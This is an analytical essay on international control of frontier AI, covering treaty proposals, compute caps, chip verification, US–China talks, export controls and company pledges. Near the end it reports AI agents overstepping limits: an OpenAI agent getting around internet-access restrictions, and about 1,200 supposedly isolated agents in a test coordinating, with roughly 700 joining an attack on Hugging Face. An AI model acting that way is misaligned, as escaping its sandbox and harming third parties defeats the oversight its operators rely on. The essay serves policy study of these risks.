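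In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 signatories the next day. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reports that nine more countries signed soon afterwards, which would make 30. The United States and China did not sign. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that leaders from 31 countries took part in a follow-up video meeting in October, and that experts from interested states will now discuss possible international mechanisms. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested starting with a pilot scheme in which countries share reports of AI failures and near misses, as the aviation industry does.

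Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the leaders' interest. But he thought the urgency of the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

France organised a second appeal, the "Paris call", on 9 November. Six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta have not signed. The signatory companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. The September call does not mention shutdown, but under the Paris call each company would decide for itself when to act. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

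### Former officials and security experts

In the week before the September call, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons organisation, made a similar appeal. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that governments have managed global risks such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Robinson belongs to The Elders, a group of former leaders that has asked for an international AI safety body since May 2023. She repeated that request in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, after a summit in Seoul where governments and companies had made only voluntary commitments. A declaration on The Elders' website goes further and calls for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, with shared means of verification.

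The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a useful model for an AI inspectorate. In 2023 it confirmed that its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. The organisation's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, so a powerful state cannot block one alone. But no member used this right in the treaty's first 25 years, although some accused others of cheating. Members of an AI agency might be equally reluctant to use such a right.

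The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes narrower proposals made in September 2026 by an American and a Chinese security expert. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants rules that stop AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the term for different levels of automation.

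These proposals need only two governments and no new organisation. They build on a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A hotline would help when one government has to decide within minutes whether an attack was deliberate. The limits on military AI would be hard to verify, because an outsider who traced a cyberattack to a government's computers still could not tell whether a person had approved it. Neither expert's proposals would limit the training of more powerful models.

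### An inspectorate that controls access to chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes giving inspectors a way to apply pressure. He describes four institutions: national regulation, an international agency, an agreement on chips, and a joint project led by the United States.

National regulators would first require developers to report any training run above a set amount of computing, such as 10²⁶ operations. Later, such runs might need advance approval, as rocket launches already do. An International AI Agency would then agree common standards, check that countries met them and help poorer members benefit from AI. It would start with joint testing by national AI safety institutes and send inspectors into data centres only in its fifth phase. Belfield expects this to take a long time, since the IAEA took more than a decade after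 its founding to agree its model for comprehensive inspections.

The third institution is the Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly restricts exports of nuclear material to states without safeguards. The chip agreement would need few founding members, because the supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. According to Belfield, each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

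Withholding chips would work slowly. If the best chips double in performance every two years, a country that lost access would have chips half as good as its rivals' new ones after two years, and a quarter as good after four. That is a serious penalty for a country planning a long AI programme, but a training run takes only months. The agreement could therefore discourage a country from defying the agency, but could not halt a run on chips the country already had.

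Belfield also discusses a faster method, similar to Bostrom's coded messages for data centres, in which each chip would need regular permission to keep working. Whoever issued the permissions could stop a run within hours. If the chip's American designer issued them, the US government could use the method against other countries, but nobody could use it against the United States.

Belfield's proposal relied partly on an American executive order that required developers to report large training runs, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Belfield also thought the agency would probably consist of US allies, without China, because of espionage fears and the dispute over chip exports. It would then be unable to inspect the United States' main rival. He points out that the agreement would at least let China regain access to advanced chips if it accepted inspection, which existing export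 controls do not. Importers such as the United Arab Emirates might resent being shut out by countries that kept the chips for themselves, much as India resents the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### A pause button and a ban

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would prevent anyone from training a model using more than a set amount of computation. Governments would restrict the production and export of chips. A global register would record who held them, and sellers would have to check their customers' identities. The chips themselves could have built-in limits that stop them from exceeding a number of operations, connecting into a large cluster or running an unapproved model.

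The paper gives two examples of limits from earlier regulatory proposals: 10²⁰ operations a second for a computing cluster and 10²⁵ operations for a training run. At 40 per cent efficiency, a cluster just below the first limit could exceed the second in about three days. A regulator therefore has to know both how large a cluster is and what it is doing. The second limit is below the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Belfield gives for GPT-4, a model from 2023, so applying it today would stop companies from training many kinds of model they already sell.

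The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence to destroy humanity if anyone builds it with current methods, would set an even lower limit. Its researchers have drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, would have to keep it at a registered and monitored site. Members would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make it easier to cheat on the agreement.

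*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by two of MIRI's leaders, would ban parties from developing superintelligence "by any means" in its first article. An international body would monitor compliance, and members could use force as a last resort, even against countries that never joined. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by MIRI researcher Scher, discusses sanctions against violators and the destruction of their AI infrastructure.

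Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, wants a similar prohibition. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a ban on training AI with more than an agreed amount of compute. Members would also protect whistleblowers, test emergency plans and negotiate an agency to enforce the treaty. Miotti now leads ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, suggests that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of countries that do the same.

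The claim that no state has an interest in superintelligence depends on what governments believe about controlling it. Suppose a government thinks that a superintelligence it controls would be worth 10, while one that escapes control would cost it 100. If p is its estimate of the chance of keeping control, it gains on average from building one when:

10p > 100(1 − p), so p > 0.91

A less confident government would want the ban even if its rivals were free to build, so few states would need watching. But if the prize were worth 50, the confidence threshold would fall to 0.67. A single optimistic government with enough chips could defeat the ban, so the treaty would still need inspectors and a way to stop that government.

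| Proposal | Who joins | What triggers action | Who decides | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 call | Any UN member | A model crosses a capability threshold | States, at a meeting | No one |
| Sisson and Jiang | The United States and China | A military incident that involves AI | Each government | Each government |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | The United States and its allies first | A country fails to meet the agency's standards | The agency | Chip-exporting states |
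| Compute Pause Button | Countries that make or use advanced chips | A cluster or training run exceeds a limit | Regulators, with expert advice | Regulators, chip suppliers and the chips themselves |
| MIRI's draft | A coalition led by the United States and China | A large run, unregistered chips or banned research | An international body, or members with credible evidence | Members, by sanctions and finally force |
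| Miotti's 2023 treaty | States that agree to the cap | A training run exceeds the cap | Members, until they create an agency | The future agency |

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would probably begin with chips, because a large training run needs so many. An H100 chip can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that rate, it would perform about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a 90-day run.

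| Size of run (operations) | H100 chips needed | Power, including cooling | American homes that use as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | 37,500 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | 3,750 |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | 375 |

Newer chips each do more work, so the real numbers would be lower, but a frontier training run would still be hard to hide from determined inspectors. Belfield thinks a register of advanced chips could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and four large American buyers. Inspectors would then visit data centres to check that the registered chips were there.

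Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly moves 32,000 of them, enough for the largest run in the table. Inspectors who check 93 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the country moves only 320, they need to check about 9,400. MIRI's low limit is much harder to police than Belfield's because a violation can be a hundred times smaller.

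Inspectors could also send a chip a coded question and time the reply to help verify its location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so the round trip to a chip 8,000 km farther away than it should be would take at least 80 milliseconds longer. (Belfield's figure of a few microseconds corresponds to less than a kilometre.) The chip would need a key that its owner could not extract and give to a different machine nearby.

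Electricity use provides a separate check. Satellites can spot new power lines and cooling equipment, and a utility's records show when a site is running at full load. But a data centre serving millions of customers can look much like one training a new model, so inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were computing.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by comparing the developer's records with what its chips were able to do. If a company reports a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations but kept 32,000 chips busy for 90 days, about half of the chips' work is unreported. Nuclear inspectors look for missing plutonium in the same way, and in both cases a small percentage error at a large site can hide a significant amount. These 32,000 chips perform about 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so an error of 1 per cent is 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI would allow for one model.

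Remote checks could narrow the gap without exposing trade secrets. Belfield describes a system that sends randomly chosen chips a problem to solve. If a chip that is supposed to be idle fails to answer in time, it may be running something its owner has not declared. The auditor learns nothing about the computation itself and so cannot tell a forbidden training run from ordinary customer work. A suspicious result would therefore have to lead to a closer inspection.

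### What could escape them

Once a developer has trained a model, someone may steal its weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Thirteen H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the model. That is fewer than the 16 that MIRI would leave unregistered, so counting chips would not reveal such a copy. Belfield therefore wants governments to set security standards for developers. In 2024 he reported that no company yet had the protection needed to thwart criminal gangs or insiders reliably. Chips that run only approved models would also help, but existing chips have no such lock.

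More efficient training methods also weaken every limit on computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the computing needed for a given language model roughly every eight months. At that pace, a model that takes 32,000 chips about three months to train today would take 4,000 chips the same time in two years, and a single chip in ten. Nobody knows whether progress will continue for that long, but even a few years of it would make a fixed limit useless.

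Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly lower the limit, whenever a company reaches a known level of performance with less computing than before. Members would have to let the experts tighten the rules without a new treaty, as the European Commission can adjust the thresholds in the EU's AI law. Each reduction would also subject more businesses to the limit. MIRI's proposed ban instead targets the research that makes this possible, but an idea leaves far less evidence than a data centre. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers, and many scientists would see the ban as censorship.

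A cheating state could also divide a run among small sites. A hundred buildings with 320 chips each would match the chip count of the largest run in the table, and each building would use only about as much power as a big supermarket. Training across distant sites is slower and more difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Belfield concedes that better methods for distributed training would weaken his proposals. Limits on how fast chips can communicate might prevent such training, but only on chips not yet sold.

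Verification would work best soon after an agreement begins, while dangerous training runs still need large sites, and against a country that has to import its chips. It would be much less reliable against a state that makes its own chips and has years to prepare. A short pause would be easier to verify than a permanent ban.

### Lessons and limits of the nuclear comparison

Most of these designs borrow from the control of nuclear weapons. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reviewed 43 of them. Her review shows which objections recur, but it cannot show that nuclear weapons are a better comparison than aviation or finance, because she included only work that uses the nuclear comparison.

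Critics of an "IAEA for AI" point out that the IAEA itself has trouble enforcing its findings. Software is harder to track than uranium, and AI changes faster than international organisations do. Like Zaidi and Dafoe, the critics also cite the role of private companies and AI's less visible dangers, which governments still disagree about.

The last objection is weaker than it looks. In 1946 both superpowers understood what an atomic bomb could do but still failed to agree on international control. Evidence of danger might persuade governments to negotiate, but it would not solve the sequencing problem. Private ownership is not a decisive objection either, since nuclear inspectors visit company-owned plants.

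Belfield accepts that a finished model is intangible, but replies that training one requires expensive, visible equipment. In a study of nuclear verification that Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker similarly argues that inspectors could reduce the difficulties to a level that past treaties have managed, provided they concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance. Governments have yet to test most of these methods at scale. Hatz also notes two differences from nuclear verification that remain even if inspectors concentrate on hardware. Chips give off no detectable radiation, and releasing a model's weights, which lets anyone copy the finished model, has no nuclear equivalent.

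Her main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because learning that a nuclear method would not work for AI keeps governments from copying it. The best example is the speed of AI progress. If an AI agency took as long as the IAEA did to agree on proper inspections, new training methods could make its original limits obsolete before those inspections began.

### Several bodies instead of one

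Other researchers doubt that a single agency is likely or desirable. In a 2024 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping institutions with no common superior. Cameron Kerry and colleagues similarly argued at Brookings in 2025 for a network of governments, companies and standards bodies.

The case for separate bodies rests partly on the variety of problems AI causes. Experts on hiring discrimination have little to contribute to a treaty on nuclear command systems, and bodies dealing with the two problems need different members. Separate bodies can also begin work when they are ready, without waiting for the United States and China to settle everything. If one fails or a powerful state captures it, the others can continue. The September call, the Paris call and the national safety institutes already look more like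 a network than the start of one agency.

Overlap can help find violations. If four independent bodies each have a 40 per cent chance of noticing a secret training run, the chance that at least one notices is 87 per cent. Stopping the run is harder if several bodies must act together. If three groups of chip suppliers must all cut off the offender, and each is 70 per cent likely to do so, the chance that all three act is only 34 per cent. The accused state could also take its case to whichever body had the most lenient rules or the most sympathetic members.

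Export controls on China give some idea of how well such pressure works. The United States began withholding its best AI chips in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands later restricted sales of chip-making equipment. Chinese companies have had less computing power than they wanted, but they have continued to train advanced models. A coalition of suppliers can slow a determined country with a large industry of its own, but so far has not stopped one. Stopping the United States this way would be even harder, because it designs most of the chips, and suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands would be threatening a country that helps protect them.

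A single agency would have some advantages over a network. It could issue one finding that a training run had exceeded the limit, and members could agree beforehand on the consequences. But if the violator were the United States or China, the agency would depend on the same governments for enforcement. It could not seize a data centre from a nuclear-armed state without risking a war.

Some strategists would rely on that risk. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power threatens to sabotage its rivals' projects to deter them from seeking superintelligence. This requires no agency, and no state recognises another's right to command it. MIRI's draft would add agreed limits and shared evidence, but its final stage also relies on states using force against one another, so both proposals fit Waltz's concept of self-help.

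Locking chips so that they need coded permissions to run is the only method in these proposals that might halt a leading state's training run without force. If several countries had to renew the permissions, and the United States and China each depended on locked chips, neither could continue a run after the others refused. Both would first have to replace or modify the chips they already own, and let foreign inspectors confirm that their factories were making only locked chips.

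## Whether the United States, China and the AI firms would accept a higher authority

Halting a leading AI project without force, whether through locked chips or any other means, would need the consent of the United States, China and the companies that train the models. In late 2026 the two governments were discussing AI more often than before, but each was trying to depend less on the other. The companies had promised to accept more outside scrutiny but had not given anyone the right to stop them.

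### What Trump and Xi have agreed

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which differ even on the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the channel was not yet working and that senior officials still contacted one another directly.

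A channel like this helps only if the receiving government can believe what it hears. Suppose AI agents from an American company attack a Chinese bank, and China thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington ordered it. If an innocent government would always deny it and a guilty one would deny it 90 per cent of the time, a denial lowers China's estimate only to about 28 per cent. If the denial comes with computer logs that a guilty government could fake only 20 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to about 8 per cent. The two governments would therefore have to share evidence that their companies normally keep secret.

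The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, hoped to go slightly further. Before the next summit, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese version is compatible with Bessent's account but less specific. In it, Xi urges the two countries to keep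 AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua).

The understanding covers more than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. However, "involved" could mean that a person approves every strike or only that a person starts the operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation would satisfy the rule without exercising much control.

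| Step | Position in late November 2026 | Place on the scale of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September | Consultation |
| Channel for serious incidents | Agreed in September but not working in mid-November | Consultation |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it | Consultation, though shared tests could become common standards |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Agreed orally, according to Bessent | A promise by each government, with no body to define or check it |

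Neither government has delegated any power, but these steps could prevent an accidental war, and they give officials practice discussing a subject both countries treat as secret. The two militaries have a similar forum. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draft an action plan on strategic stability, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

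### What each government says it would refuse

Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. VOA also quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good" and saying "we have to watch it". He seems willing to discuss its dangers with China but not to let an international body set limits.

American policy could change. Republicans lost seats in the November midterm elections, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants a ban on superintelligence and an urgent pause in advanced AI development. But a new Congress could do little to secure a treaty while the president opposes one, because only he can negotiate it and he can veto bills.

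China sounds more favourable to international rules. Its foreign ministry told reporters in November that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization open to all countries. The organization would give China influence among states that American-led groups leave out, and it could operate without inspecting anyone.

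Inspection is harder for China to accept. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, thinks Beijing cannot agree to checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Chatham House may be too quick to rule out inspection, because some of the checks that Belfield describes would test whether chips are idle without revealing what they compute. China has not publicly said whether it would accept even those, and the United States has not offered to undergo them.

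### Chip controls as a form of rule

The United States already has some power over AI development abroad because it controls exports of advanced chips, most of which American companies design. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, began deciding case by case whether to allow sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The H200 is a tier below Nvidia's best, and Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that it was still the most advanced chip China could buy.

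Chinese companies could still rent better chips in other countries. On 15 November, four days before Trump met Xi, BIS (2026) announced a rule to restrict this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs an American licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide, even to someone who buys the chips second-hand. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies.

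The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch. At 40 per cent efficiency, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so Chinese companies could rent enough for ordinary business but not for a frontier training run. BIS also adds together the chips in data centres that are networked to work as one, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting a run across sites.

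The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that licences are also required for the United Arab Emirates, except for dealings among companies the United States has already approved. The same day BIS announced these requirements, the State Department said that Singapore and the Emirates had joined the United States and seven other countries in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Even close partners therefore had little assurance against American restrictions.

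### Authority, or only leverage?

A foreign data centre owner who follows the rule is obeying an American command outside American territory. Whether this makes the United States an authority depends on why the owner obeys. Most owners probably obey because they want more chips. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and blacklists against countries that tolerate evasion. If a country lost only its access to chips, it would be losing the benefit of a bargain, but these further penalties make the arrangement look more like an imposition.

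American lawyers disagree with the government about how far its powers extend. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that selling computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for broader powers. A company that challenged the new rule in court might therefore have a reasonable case. Foreign governments would have even less reason to feel bound by it.

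But leverage can produce institutions. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister announced shortly before the rule that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. An international inspectorate would need the same information. If Malaysia kept collecting it after Chinese chips became a good substitute for American ones, that would be evidence that it valued the rules and was not just protecting its chip supply.

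China rejects the American claim. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of one country's law to control people elsewhere. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes a threat of countermeasures. China has the means to carry out that threat. In October 2025 it announced worldwide controls on products containing its rare earths, minerals that chipmakers need, and then suspended them as part of a trade truce. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the truce now runs until 10 January 2027.

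### How controls encourage China to build its own chips

Export controls also reduce the value to China of depending on American chips. Suppose those chips are worth 10 a year to China. If it builds its own industry, it gets 5 in the first year, rising by 1 a year to 9 in the fifth, for a total of 35 over the five years. If it relies on American chips, there is some chance each year that Washington cuts it off for good, after which it gets only 3 a year because it has not prepared.

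| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Expected value of relying on American chips for five years | Value of building its own |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.8 | 35 |
| 20% | 33.8 | 35 |

In this invented case, China buys American chips if it thinks the annual risk is 10 per cent but builds its own industry if it thinks the risk is 20 per cent. Real governments can do some of both, and China would want its own industry for military reasons anyway. But each unexpected restriction makes the higher estimate more plausible.

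Bessent reported that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to develop domestic alternatives, and he thought China was "probably many years behind". This is weak evidence because he was defending American policy. Poor sales do not show that the alternatives are good either, since the Chinese government has discouraged some purchases. If he is right, the United States has several years in which it could offer China valuable access to chips in return for inspections. Belfield's chip agreement would make this offer, but the current controls do not.

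The two countries are also separating their markets for AI services, as Waltz's theory predicts. In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry called the decision discriminatory (People's Daily, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

### What the June suspension taught American allies

The June 2026 US order that led Anthropic to switch off two models showed allies that they could lose access to a model far faster than to chips. A data centre keeps the chips it has already bought, but a customer who uses a model over the internet can lose it within hours. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign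 access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) describes it as a reversal of American policy.

The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, responded to the suspension by raising technological sovereignty and mentioning his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips (*USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, on the Estonian site am.ee, 2026). Britain is one of America's closest allies and had done nothing to provoke the suspension. Anthropic released a successor to one of the models in September, but foreign customers now know that access depends on an American official's judgement.

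A treaty could offer other states American models in return for giving up their own frontier AI, and require Washington to consult them before an emergency suspension. But how much this promise constrained Washington would depend on what its partners could do if it broke it.

### What the companies have promised

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

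Evaluators inside a company could discover a dangerous capability while a model is still in training, which would avoid the main weakness of tests before release. Their role corresponds to the inspection step on the scale of authority, except that the company chooses to admit them. Unless its contract with them forbids it, the company could ignore their warning or end the arrangement.

Employees can provide another check. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them silent, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the dangers were not yet illegal. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. A company's promise is more credible when its employees can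 report a breach, but somebody still has to act on the report.

Coordinating the pace of progress is the hardest of Amodei's steps for companies to take by themselves. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead. If all the leading companies agreed to slow down, they might break American competition law, so they would probably need permission from Congress or the government. Chinese companies would also have to take part, or the American companies would face the same problem.

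On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not law. He later appointed Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, so it could perhaps punish one that advertised these safeguards and secretly ignored them. Investors could also sue over false statements. Both remedies apply only after the fact, and a company could avoid them by openly withdrawing its promise. The American nuclear industry's private inspectors, by comparison, had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

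| Question | US–Chinese understandings | American chip controls | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was bound? | The two governments, but only politically | Anyone in the world who sells or transfers the chips | Six American companies |
| What could the authority do without fresh consent? | No authority exists | Refuse licences, change the rules and penalise violators | Auditors can examine what the company allows |
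| Could members refuse or leave? | Yes | They could do without the chips, at a heavy cost | Yes |
| Who enforced its decisions? | Each government, for itself | The US government | The companies' own boards and auditors |
| What did the strongest state do? | It sought warnings and talks but rejected international regulation | It wrote the rules and favoured American-owned buyers | It brought the companies together without making their promises law |

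AI companies sometimes pause work voluntarily. In September OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It then shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. These decisions cost it money, so its safety rules are more than publicity. But OpenAI itself decided when the danger was serious enough to stop and will decide when to resume.

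Chatham House doubts that regulators could judge such decisions well. It compares the £100 million over two years that Britain first gave its AI Safety Institute with the $527 billion that large data-centre companies were expected to invest in 2026, a figure their plans have since exceeded. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because examining a model costs much less than building one. Chesterman (2026) gives a more balanced account in *Architecture Without an Architect*, arguing that companies make the technical decisions but states still control markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. The June order supports him, since one letter from the Commerce Department was enough to take two models away from every customer.

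### Do the great powers want a treaty at all?

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that no major power wants a treaty the others could accept, which is a more basic obstacle than distrust. Most proposals assume that states want roughly the same result and need a clever institution to reach it. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it needs little from other countries. A treaty would require both it and China to expose secret work to inspectors. Smaller powers have little to bargain with, and the leading powers may suspect them of using a treaty to catch up.

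He adds that governments keep changing their minds about what AI is for. Officials might spend two years negotiating about fake videos and jobs, only for their presidents to decide that AI is mainly a military matter and reopen the negotiations. He cites the European Union's AI law, which nearly failed when negotiators had to revise it after chatbots became popular.

His argument explains American behaviour better than Chinese behaviour, which he says he does not know well. It also leaves out the United States' need for Chinese models to be safe. Bessent complained in November of "dangerous" Chinese models that people use for cyberattacks, and no American regulator can make a Chinese company fix its safeguards. American law would not help either if a Chinese model escaped human control. Washington has more to gain from rules that bind both countries as Chinese models become stronger.

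Leicht's point about allies is harder to answer. He observes that earlier American governments made concessions to partners through bodies such as NATO and Intelsat, while the present government resists even small ones. The November chip rule, with its licences for Singapore and the Emirates, fits this description. MacAskill's joint project would give eight allies a say in major decisions, so it would need a very different American attitude.

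Leicht still expects governments to make narrow deals in response to particular harms, and he recommends drafting short, separable measures now so that exhausted leaders can adopt them at an emergency summit. One of his models is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, partly because Britain could no longer afford the race. The treaty had no inspectorate, since other navies could see or hear of a new battleship. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later. Rivals can therefore limit a decisive weapon for over a decade without a common authority, but they need to be able to observe it, and the agreement may end when one of them expects to do better without it.

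### The Hugging Face attack as a test of crisis

A second Chatham House text argues that progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious, because a crisis forces leaders to decide quickly and makes it harder for opponents to block them. Its examples are the Chernobyl disaster, which led to new nuclear safety rules, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stronger banking standards. Chesterman likewise points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations followed world wars. The Chatham House text cites Leicht and makes several of the same points, so its view is not independent of his.

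One of its hypothetical crises is a failure that shows people have less control over AI than they thought. Something close to this happened between 11 and 13 July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

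Within eleven weeks of the company's disclosure on 16 July, an American senator opened an inquiry and leaders of 20 countries called for work on an international institution. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel, and the White House obtained its voluntary accord. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. The attack probably contributed to some of this, but it is hard to say how much, because other incidents and more capable models were also worrying governments.

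None of these steps gave anyone authority to stop a training run. By mid-September Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. This response is evidence against the idea that any alarming incident will overcome resistance, but it is only a weak test of Chatham House's argument, because the attack did not kill anyone or bring down a bank, and most voters never noticed its effects. OpenAI could also treat the attack as a failure of its own security that better safeguards would prevent.

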